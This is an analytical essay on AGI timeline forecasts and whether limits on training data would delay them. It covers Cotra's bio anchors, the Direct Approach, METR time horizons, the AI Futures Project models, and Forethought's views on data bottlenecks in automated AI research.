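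With Cotra's central values, the model needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points. The middle of the short range is 32 seconds, which gives 650 million years of experience in total. The middle of the long range is about a year, which gives 650 trillion years. That is a millionfold difference in data, and it accounts for nearly all of the ten-millionfold difference between the two medians. (Cotra combined probability distributions rather than central values, so the medians don't match the simple product exactly.)

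These amounts far exceed the supply of text. A person reading at normal speed covers about 150 tokens in 32 seconds, so even the short horizon anchor would need nearly 100,000 trillion tokens, over 300 times Epoch AI's estimate of the usable public supply. If each data point were a single token, the model would need 650 trillion tokens, about twice that supply.

Cotra set this problem aside and estimated the computation assuming the data would be available. Much of the data wouldn't have to be text. She imagined long-horizon training as many copies of an agent competing and cooperating in simulated worlds for years of subjective time, with human feedback making up a tiny part of the data.

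The huge totals also depend on the model having to be about as large as a brain. For a model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's figure for today's frontier models, the formula gives about 25 trillion data points, which developers can easily supply if each token counts as a data point. If a model of that size is enough for transformative AI and learns mostly from predicting text, the formula gives no reason to expect a shortage.

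### The case for a long horizon, and for a short one

Cotra called the effective horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. In arguing for a long one, she assumed that a transformative model must learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Standard training is far less efficient, and she saw no sign of rapid improvement. Developers would therefore need meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a model with its own, better way of learning.

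Evolution seems to have done something similar with animals, over generations that lasted months or years. Telling which of two similar models learns better may also take a long stretch of experience. If so, each data point has to be that long.

She also gave several reasons why the horizon could be much shorter:

- People can reward behavior that usually pays off later, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework.
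- A model can learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into long arguments.
- Skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. A model that has really learned addition can add numbers of any length.
- The parts of a task that need long feedback may be simple. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 trained with a horizon of about two minutes, though a game lasts about 20. It won largely through fast combat, with mediocre overall strategy.

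Most training would mix short and long tasks, so the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. Suppose the possible horizons are 1 second, 10 seconds, 100 seconds and so on, up to a billion seconds. A fixed share of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on, with the longest getting whatever is left. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%, a difference of a factor of about 150,000. Nobody knows which average is closer to what a transformative model would need.

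### Can anyone measure the horizon?

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), all at OpenAI, tested part of the idea in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained models to label handwritten digits, with a reward for each correct label. Each label affected only its own reward, but they had the training method credit earlier labels too, and varied how far back the credit went, from 1 step to 256. More misplaced credit adds more noise, so the model needs more samples to average it out.

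The number of samples needed to reach 99% accuracy closely followed

samples = a + b × h

where h is the horizon in steps, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the accuracy required. Part of the need for data therefore has nothing to do with the horizon. If a task needs 1 million samples plus 10,000 for each step, going from 1 step to 100 only about doubles the total. Going from 10,000 steps to 100,000 raises it almost tenfold.

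Cotra's formula has no fixed part, so it can exaggerate how much more data a longer horizon requires. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fixed part ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks. Their experiment was also unusually easy in that the model got a reward at every step and never had to explore. According to *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a discussion of the paper, accounting for rare rewards could raise the estimate of how much data is needed.

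The same study supports the broader idea that some tasks need much more data than others. To use computation most efficiently, a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* reaches a more skeptical conclusion. Feedback arrives in under a second when balancing a pole and after months or years when running a company, so the horizons of these tasks might differ by a factor of 100 million. But someone learning to run a company gets a lot of feedback from single meetings and conversations, and nobody knows how to divide the job into shorter tasks or how much weight to give each one. Measuring the horizon by experiment is also hard, since even leading laboratories have made mistakes when fitting simpler scaling laws.

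Another problem is that applying the formula to the final task would overestimate the training needed, because a developer can train a model mostly on short tasks and use only a little data from long ones. Developers already train language models this way, pretraining them on single tokens and then giving them a smaller amount of practice on longer tasks. This is good evidence that the effective horizon is short, at least for the abilities current models have.

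### The Chinchilla correction

Cotra wrote before DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which found that data should grow in line with the number of parameters. Jacob Hilton worked out the effect in a reply to nostalgebraist's post about that paper. If data grows with P rather than P^0.8, a model 100,000 times larger needs

100,000 / 100,000^0.8 = 100,000^0.2 = 10

times as much data as the original formula implies, and 10 times as much computation. A direct comparison gives almost the same answer. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs 6 × 10^15 tokens, about nine times the formula's 6.5 × 10^14 data points.

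Hilton thought this would delay the forecast by a few years for anyone who relied on the anchors that use the formula. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that Chinchilla should bring advanced AI closer, since its better training method let developers get the same performance at lower cost. nostalgebraist agreed that the real date should move closer, but pointed out that Cotra's model fixes the number of parameters by analogy with the brain. Its forecast therefore depends on when a model of that size can be trained, however good smaller ones become.

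The correction may also be smaller than tenfold, because Cotra used a broad range for α and already gave substantial weight to data growing as fast as parameters or faster.

### Turning data into years

To convert a difference in data into years, one needs the growth rate of effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better methods. If a requirement rises by a factor of R and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the delay is

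years = ln(R) / ln(g)

The table uses three growth rates. The lowest is roughly what Cotra's assumptions imply for the years after 2025: spending on training doubles every two years, the price of computation halves every two and a half, and better methods halve the computation needed every two to three. The other two come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review of the forecast that the blogger Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. Alexander writes that Cotra expected growth of 3.6 times a year and that the actual rate was 10.7.

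| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay from 10 times the data | 1,000 times | 10 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 17.6 years |
| 3.6 times | 1.8 years | 5.4 years | 12.6 years |
| 10.7 times | 1 year | 2.9 years | 6.8 years |

The last column shows the effect of switching from the short horizon anchor to the long one. At the growth rate Cotra expected, that choice alone moves the date by 12.6 years. At the higher rate, it moves the date by 6.8 years, while the Chinchilla correction moves it by only one year.

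The same method gives rough dates. The next table starts from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and shows when effective compute would reach each anchor's median if growth never slowed.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Date at 3.6 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2040 | 2031 |
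| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2038 |

These dates are only illustrations. Chips, power and money could slow growth well before the 2030s, which would affect the later dates most. Cotra expected growth to slow after 2025, and she capped spending on one training run at 1% of the largest economy's output. Largely for these reasons, her own median was later, at about 2052, which she rounded to 2050. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040.

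### What the forecast got wrong

Alexander thinks Cotra's framework held up very well but that one wrong estimate ruined its forecast. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. But she expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200%, a tripling. Computation grew 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute, which combines the two, grew 10.7-fold. Cotra also left out the growing length of training runs, which made a smaller difference.

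She based her estimate of efficiency mainly on one study of image classifiers, and said she had spent less time on that estimate than on any other part of the model. Astral Codex Ten reports that when John Crox put updated growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the forecast, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

The review is less convincing on horizon length. Alexander argues that the choice of horizon hardly matters over a range of 12 orders of magnitude, compared with efficiency gains that compound every year. But the short and long medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, more than half of that range, and 6.8 years is a long time when the whole forecast points to around 2030. Alexander is more convincing in arguing that the long and short anchors roughly cancel out in Cotra's average, so keeping only a horizon of hours to days barely changes her median. That makes the median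 fairly robust but doesn't remove the uncertainty around it.

Alexander also concludes from recent progress that a horizon of seconds is too short. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete. By February 2026 the best models were approaching tasks that take a person a day, and the best models now often finish longer ones. Alexander thinks a horizon of years is probably unnecessary, because people can break most projects into shorter pieces.

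This confuses the length of task a model can do, which METR measures, with H, the amount of experience it takes to get useful feedback in training. A model could learn to do day-long tasks mostly from feedback on single tokens and short exercises, and Cotra listed this as one way the short horizon anchor could be right. The progress is therefore evidence against needing very long horizons, but it doesn't rule out a short one.

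### The lifetime anchor and the largest training runs

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% because it implied that transformative AI was almost affordable in 2020. She found it hard to believe that so many rich companies would have missed the opportunity.

The largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 500 times the computation of a human brain up to age 32. That is half of the anchor's first median, 10^27 FLOP, and a twentieth of its adjusted median, 10^28 FLOP. Developers may have done larger runs without disclosing them.

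The anchor assumes the methods of 2020, so it should be compared with effective compute. If efficiency tripled every year for five years, the effective compute of the largest known run would be about 240 times its actual compute, or 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, which is 12 times the adjusted median. With the efficiency gains Cotra expected, the run's effective compute would be only about 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

Judging by the measured efficiency gains, developers have passed the lifetime anchor, but AI has not yet transformed the economy as the industrial revolution did. This is evidence against the anchor but doesn't refute it, because Cotra gave it a long tail of higher values. The efficiency gains may also be smaller for the abilities a transformative model needs than for the tasks researchers measured. Still, the AI systems of 2026 can prove famous theorems, so a requirement within a few orders of magnitude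 of the anchor looks much more plausible than it did in 2020.

### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu wanted a forecast that didn't depend on comparisons with the brain. They estimate how much training a model needs before it can write long passages that could be mistaken for a person's, and they take this ability as proof of competence. Epoch AI calls their method the Direct Approach.

They measure success by how much output a judge must see to be confident that a model produced it, and call this k-performance. In their chess example, a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves to recognize a program. Almost all games are shorter, so the program's play is practically indistinguishable from a grandmaster's.

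For text, the scaling law supplies the number. If L is the model's loss and E is the loss of a perfect predictor, each token gives an ideal judge L − E units of evidence on average. A judge who starts with even odds needs ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 units, to be 90% sure. Real judges miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the result by a slowdown factor, s:

tokens needed ≈ 2.2 × s / (L − E)

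Nobody has reliable measurements of s, so Epoch AI polled its staff, and its *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a median of 53. By the corrected scaling law, Chinchilla's loss is 0.154 above E. An ideal judge could therefore tell its writing from a human's after 14 tokens. With s at 53, a typical human expert would need about 760 tokens, the length of a short blog post.

The threshold for transformative AI is also a judgment. Epoch AI thinks software is most likely to transform the world by automating science, so it sets the threshold at text that could pass as human-written for the length of a scientific paper. Its staff's estimates of that length give a range of about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens, with a middle value of about 21,000.

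### How much data the Direct Approach assumes

Barnett and Besiroglu calculate the computation needed by assuming that developers always use the compute-optimal amount of data and that the supply is unlimited. The table shows what is needed to reach the middle threshold of 21,000 tokens with the middle slowdown of 53, first with DeepMind's original constants and then with the corrected ones from Besiroglu and colleagues.

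| Constants | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.1 × 10^15 | 2.1 million trillion | 2.7 × 10^34 |
| Corrected | 1.1 × 10^15 | 12,000 trillion | 7.8 × 10^31 |

The correction halves the number of parameters but cuts the data required by a factor of about 170, because the data penalty in the corrected law falls much faster as data grows. The corrected requirement of 12,000 trillion tokens is still 40 times the usable supply of public text.

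The formula can also be used to estimate how far the available text could go. If a developer used all 300 trillion tokens in a compute-optimal run, the model would have about 15 trillion parameters, and its writing would pass as human for about 5,000 tokens. With the same data and unlimited parameters, it would pass for about 11,000 tokens, or some 8,000 words. That is about half the middle threshold, but well within Epoch AI's range and as long as many scientific papers.

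If the slowdown and the threshold are independent and Epoch AI's ranges are accurate, there is about a 40% chance that 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a model of unlimited size, and about a 28% chance for a compute-optimal model. The supply of text therefore makes transformative AI harder to reach by this route, but not impossible. These percentages are rough because they rely on extrapolating the scaling law far beyond the training runs used to fit it, and because the standard error of the law's constant B is more than half its value.

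### How the constants move the date

With the original constants, Epoch AI's interactive model gave a median date of 2033 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance by 2025 and 79% by 2100. In 2024, Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested how much the corrected constants would change such a forecast, using a separate version of the model that Epoch AI had published as a Python notebook.

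| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2054 | 2044 |
| Chance by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Chance by 2050 | 43% | 62% |
| Median compute (FLOP) | 10^36 | 10^34 |

The notebook starts from different assumptions than the interactive model and gives later dates, so its 2044 isn't an update of the model's 2033. The useful result is the ten-year shift, which comes from refitting a formula to the same experiments, without any new progress in AI. Judging by the earlier calculation, most of the shift probably comes from a lower estimate of the data needed.

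The two human judgments matter even more. Convergence Analysis changed them in the interactive model and got these results:

- Raising the threshold tenfold, so that a model has to pass for the length of ten papers instead of one, moved the median from 2033 to 2057.
- Narrowing the slowdown from a range of about 7 to 433 to one of 5 to 100 moved it to 2039.
- Assuming that judges are only 2 to 5 times slower than ideal moved it to 2076, because sharper judges catch smaller flaws and the model has to be much better to fool them.

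Barnett and Besiroglu suggest an experiment that could narrow the range for the slowdown. Researchers would show volunteers a text one word at a time, pay them to decide quickly and accurately whether a person wrote it, and compare their speed with that of an ideal judge.

The threshold is harder to test, and requiring writing to pass for human may be stricter than necessary. Under the corrected law, a compute-optimal run the size of the largest known one would produce writing that passes for human for only about 2,500 tokens. Yet models that developers trained further through practice have proved theorems that no person had managed to prove. Epoch AI calls its result a soft upper bound because the requirement may be too strict, and the figure of 12,000 trillion tokens is a soft upper bound for the same reason.

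## Forecasts that extrapolate past progress

Most current AGI forecasts extend a trend in what AI can already do, rather than calculate how much training a general system needs. This avoids guesses about brains and ideal judges. But the trend reflects everything developers added while it lasted, including data, and few of these forecasts treat data separately.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

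The best-known trend comes from METR, which times human experts on software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and estimates how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. If the horizon doubles every T months, a starting horizon of H₀ grows after t months to

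H = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons* (2026), puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. In early 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR forecaster whose month-old predictions already looked too low. Reaching a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, would require 8.6 more doublings, which would take five years at the 2019–2025 rate or 2.6 years at the recent one.

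The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans changed doubling times by less than 10%, but a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Equal steps on the chart also may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

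The formula has no term for data. Extending it assumes that whatever raised the horizon before will continue at the same rate, but growth in training text can't continue that way for long. The largest disclosed training set grew about a hundredfold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Qwen3 in 2025, to 36 trillion tokens. Another hundredfold increase would take 3,600 trillion, 12 times the usable public supply. Extending the formula therefore implicitly assumes that other data, or better use of the same data, will produce the gains that extra text used to produce.

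These forecasts also assume that the measured tasks represent other kinds of work. Most of METR's tasks are in software, where a program can check the result and practice data is easy to produce. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models did worse where the work required judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend in coding is weak evidence about fields like these unless developers find comparable data for them.

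### Effective compute and the AI Futures model

Other forecasts extend effective compute. Researchers infer its multiplier for better methods from results, so in practice the multiplier includes better data too.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has built the most detailed forecast of this kind. It predicts several milestones, including an Automated Coder, which is an AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The milestone closest to AGI is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

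AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extended METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. It then simulated how quickly a leading company would reach that level, allowing for slower growth in computing power and for AI's help with research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added company revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI) as alternatives to METR's trend.

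A simplified version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The full model gives somewhat earlier dates, partly because it lets the doubling time shrink.

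Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, writes that the model implicitly assumes data will improve in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thinks data could hold progress back either more or less than the model assumes, and guesses that modeling data would lengthen the forecast "a bit", at least where synthetic data is hard to rely on.

Two other models have no separate term for data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives the time horizon from training compute and algorithms, and concludes that it grows in proportion to compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* attributes half of recent progress to compute and half to software, and counts data as software.

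| Forecast | What it extends | Treatment of data |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend | Task length over time | No term |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Task length as compute and algorithms improve | No term |
| Forethought | Software progress | Part of software |
| AI Futures Project | Effective compute, set by coding ability or revenue | Improves in proportion to algorithms |

### What "algorithmic progress" contains

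Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same test score. If a score took 100 units of compute last year and takes 25 now, they record a fourfold gain. The gain might come from a better network design, cleaner text, or training on a larger model's answers, and the measurement doesn't separate these sources.

A 2026 article in Epoch AI's newsletter collects estimates of yearly progress in pretraining that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The author's best guess, which includes later stages of training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. But that rate implies a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two models' designs don't seem different enough to explain it.

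Better data may explain much of the gain. The article cites Beren Millidge, who points out that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Distillation can also save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute.

The other explanation is that some improvements in method help more as training runs grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. At 10^23 FLOP, the projected gain from all the improvements studied exceeds 20,000-fold, mostly from two changes, the transformer itself and Chinchilla's better balance of model size and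 data. A developer who made no further discoveries would still seem to be making algorithmic progress by building larger models. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

The Epoch AI author thinks that both explanations matter and that most of the progress may well come from data. Data also better explains why models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. But the author isn't sure data can explain that much of the progress, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

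Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is more skeptical of the fast rates themselves. Excluding the transformer and well-chosen settings for training it, Byrnes estimates that better learning methods have improved training efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, contributed perhaps a factor of 3. Five other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested together contributed less than a factor of 1.5, and Byrnes allows another factor of 2 for everything they didn't test.

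As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the saving might break down like this:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the total, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
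| Better learning methods | 5 | 25% |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5 | 14% |

Nobody measured these factors separately. Byrnes chose plausible numbers that multiply to 600, wrote the post quickly, and claims no expertise in training language models. The data factor is plausible because GPT-2 learned from pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat learned from carefully selected educational pages that suit the tests. But it may be a poor guide to the largest models, whose developers also buy expert data and train them through practice.

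The two analyses agree that better data accounts for a lot of what people call algorithmic progress, but they disagree about the overall rate. Epoch AI's author still considers tenfold a year the best guess, while Byrnes thinks the usual exponential estimates lump together one-time changes, larger training runs and double counting. Both rely heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, so their agreement about the transformer isn't independent confirmation.

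### Which gains can run out

Selecting better human text offers a limited, one-time gain in training efficiency. If a tenth of the tokens in a collection are useful for training, a perfect filter makes training at most 10 times as efficient. Developers already discard most web text, so they have already obtained much of this gain, and stricter filtering would also use up the supply of text sooner.

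Distillation lets a small model approach a larger one's ability with far fewer resources, so it can produce very large efficiency gains at a level of ability that has already been reached. It does much less to improve the best models, so a forecast that applies those gains to them will probably be too early.

Data from practice can continue to grow with computing power and the supply of tasks. Learning methods don't appear to be near a limit, since people learn from thousands of times less language than current models do. But better methods may not arrive as soon as forecasts assume. If Byrnes is right that methods improve by 30% a year, a tenfold improvement would take nearly nine years.

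Two developers with the same past rate of progress could therefore have very different prospects. One that got its gains from cleaning up web text would soon slow down, while one that found better ways for models to learn might not.

### Earlier predictions of a data shortage

In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) presented the case for a data shortage through a debate between an invented skeptic and an invented believer in larger models. The skeptic expected developers to run out of high-quality text in 2024, and argued that a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 10^35 FLOP and 100,000 times more data than seemed to be available. A few twofold improvements couldn't close that gap. Only synthetic data or self-play might, but the skeptic said nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could increase a model's underlying abilities.

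The believer replied that models were becoming good enough to learn from practice, since they could now occasionally solve some hard tasks. Patel himself gave a 70% chance that larger models, better methods and better hardware would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the skeptic was right.

The skeptic was wrong about the date, since the largest disclosed training sets were still growing in 2025. The estimated gap was also much too large, though it is still large at about 40-fold under the corrected scaling law. The doubt about reinforcement learning has held up worst, because models trained with it have since proved famous theorems.

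Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a more careful prediction at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power was growing but there was only one internet. He compared data to fossil fuel. He named agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model is used as possible ways for AI to keep advancing.

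That was a fairly good description of 2025 and 2026. The largest disclosed training sets stayed between 30 and 36 trillion tokens, and developers put much more effort into reinforcement learning, expert-written tasks, synthetic data and longer reasoning. Some forecasters briefly became more cautious. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records that Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, partly because of the "pretraining slowdown". But METR's time horizons were growing faster than before.

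Part of that acceleration may have been temporary. If reinforcement learning rises from 5% of a training budget to 50%, its share grows tenfold. That can't happen again, so afterward reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the whole budget. Kokotajlo and *METR Time Horizons* both predicted that growth would slow for this reason. It hadn't clearly slowed by November 2026, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

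The failed predictions are good evidence that people underestimated the substitutes for text, but weaker evidence that a text shortage would be harmless, because no developer is known to have used up the supply yet.

### Current forecasts

The dates below refer to different milestones, so the table doesn't rank the forecasts by optimism. Since August 2026, the AI Futures forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government measures to slow it down.

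| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | View on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 | None reported |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years | None reported |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Median of November 2028 | A plausible limit, but perhaps not for automating AI research |
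| Eli Lifland | April 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Median of about mid-2033 | Probably adds some delay |
| Metaculus forecasters | September 2026 | AGI | Median of February 2033 | No shared view |
| Ege Erdil | April 2025 | AI that can replace remote workers | Around 2045 | Jobs need much more specialized training data |

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives "minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). He has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028 since 2001, long before people worried about running out of web text. The AI Futures Project groups his original prediction with those based on the brain's computing power.

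The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reports the forecast by Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis has also proposed testing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. To pass, a system would have to get more from a fixed body of knowledge, which suggests that Hassabis doesn't think AGI is mainly a matter of adding more text. The proposal doesn't show whether he thinks a shortage of text could delay AGI.

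Kokotajlo's date appears in a reader's comment on AI Futures Project's August update, and the Metaculus date appears in another comment there. In December 2025, Kokotajlo named data efficiency and learning on the job as the two most plausible limits of current methods. He thought companies might automate AI research anyway by training on far more varied tasks and learning from all their deployed agents at once.

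Lifland's date is approximate. His median was January 2035 at the start of the year, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it about a year and a half earlier. His median changed little in August. The Q1 update also moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mostly because coding agents had improved faster than expected.

Erdil gave the 2045 estimate on the Dwarkesh Podcast, before much of the recent progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests that he and Lifland disagree more about what test scores show about real work than about how fast the scores will rise. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, whose business makes sense only if existing data leaves out much of what jobs require. A data shortage therefore matters more to his view than to the others', though the shortage is in what the data covers rather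 than in how much web text there is.

### How far a data shortage would move the date

The formula that converts a compute requirement into years can treat data separately. Let c, d and m be the yearly growth in effective compute that comes from computation, data and methods. If AGI needs R times today's effective compute, the wait is

years = ln(R) / (ln(c) + ln(d) + ln(m))

The table sets R at 10,000, which is an invented number. It sets c at 3.6, the growth in computation given in Alexander's review of Cotra's forecast. One column uses the threefold yearly gain from software in that review and attributes half of it, measured in doublings, to data. The other uses Epoch AI's tenfold gain and attributes three quarters of it to data.

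| What happens to data | Threefold software gain, half from data | Tenfold software gain, three quarters from data |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps improving as before | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| Improves half as fast | 4.4 years | 3.4 years |
| Stops improving | 5.0 years | 5.0 years |
| Stops improving, and extra computation helps half as much | 7.7 years | 7.6 years |

The faster forecast slows more when data stops improving, because more of its speed came from data. By the third row, it is no longer faster. The last row matters because a severe data shortage would also make new chips less useful, since computation and data work together.

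Published forecasts give a similar range. In December 2025, Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder, but he set his own median at mid-2032 to allow for both possible data bottlenecks and unknown errors in the model. His allowance for data alone is therefore less than two years. Kokotajlo's version with steady exponential growth reached the same milestone in 2034, or in 2030 if he used the four-month doubling time seen since reinforcement learning took off. If that faster growth depends on a supply of practice data that stops growing, the 2030 date could slip by about four years.

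Which row applies also depends on the milestone. An Automated Coder needs skills that are easy to practice and check, so a shortage of data may hardly delay it. A system that must do every remote job needs experience from fields where little data exists, so its delay could be much longer.

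## Whether data limits would slow AI that does its own research

Many of the shortest AGI forecasts assume that AI will soon do most AI research and then overcome any shortage of data. Forethought defends a version of this view in its September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, concluding that the bottlenecks would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. Four months earlier, Reed argued in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not quickly produce superhuman ability in other fields.

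### Forethought's three phases

In the first phase, developers keep scaling up their models until AI matches people at AI research. In the second, a software intelligence explosion, AI systems rapidly improve AI software inside a data center without much new hardware. In the third, AI learns the thousands of jobs in the wider economy.

The second phase starts when a company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Forethought guesses that using both would then be like having ten times the labor, because AI systems and humans have different strengths. If labor accounts for about half of research progress and compute for the rest, software would improve about three times as fast (10^0.5).

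Forethought accepts that data could significantly delay the first phase. Models have plenty of code to learn from, but much less that shows research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. If practice on one task still helps only a little with others, developers may have to build training tasks for most parts of a researcher's job. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds such tasks for leading developers, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that a shortage of human experts severely limits this work.

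So far the data shortage hasn't stopped AI from doing a growing share of research. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

For the second phase, Forethought's argument has four premises:

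1. Software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, so it doesn't depend on a growing supply of data.
2. AI companies do AI research themselves, so they can see where their systems fail at it and create data to correct each weakness.
3. Better data will become harder to get once AI passes human experts, and human writing will become less useful once AI invents new methods. Both will slow progress.
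4. The slowdown will be about the same at every step, so if each step was going to be shorter than the last, it still will be.

The first premise is only about the quantity of data. Researchers can use the same data in many experiments, but much of what people measure as software progress may come from better data.

### The human-quality ceiling

Developers have mostly improved their data by finding good work that people had already done or by paying experts to do more. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data developers can easily get this way. The ceiling is above a skilled undergraduate's solution to a problem but below a solution that no living expert could write.

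AI has to generate any training data that is better than what people have already produced. A model can spend a long time working out a better answer than it would normally give, and developers can then train the next model to give answers of that quality quickly. Developers can also give models problems that nobody has solved but whose solutions are easy to check. AI's recent proofs of open problems show that the level of existing human work is not a hard limit in mathematics.

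Making data takes more computation than finding it. Transformer cites guesses that developers use around 20% of their compute to generate data. If generating data took three times as much compute and everything else stayed the same, each step would need 0.8 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 times as much compute in total. Generating data would have to take six times as much compute to double the total. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, which seems reasonable from this rough calculation for fields where AI can check its own work.

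Forethought also points out that in many areas, nearly all the available data is already in use. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect of data limits is probably small.

### The paradigm tax

Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs. If AI invents a replacement, there will be no comparable body of writing about it. AI might therefore match people at working with existing methods but do worse than them with methods it invents. Forethought calls this disadvantage the paradigm tax.

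AI could write papers about its inventions, but current models need far more data than people do to learn something well, so a few papers wouldn't be enough. It would have to produce a large and varied collection of explanations, programs and exercises. A company could avoid producing this data by staying with familiar methods, but it would miss out on better ones.

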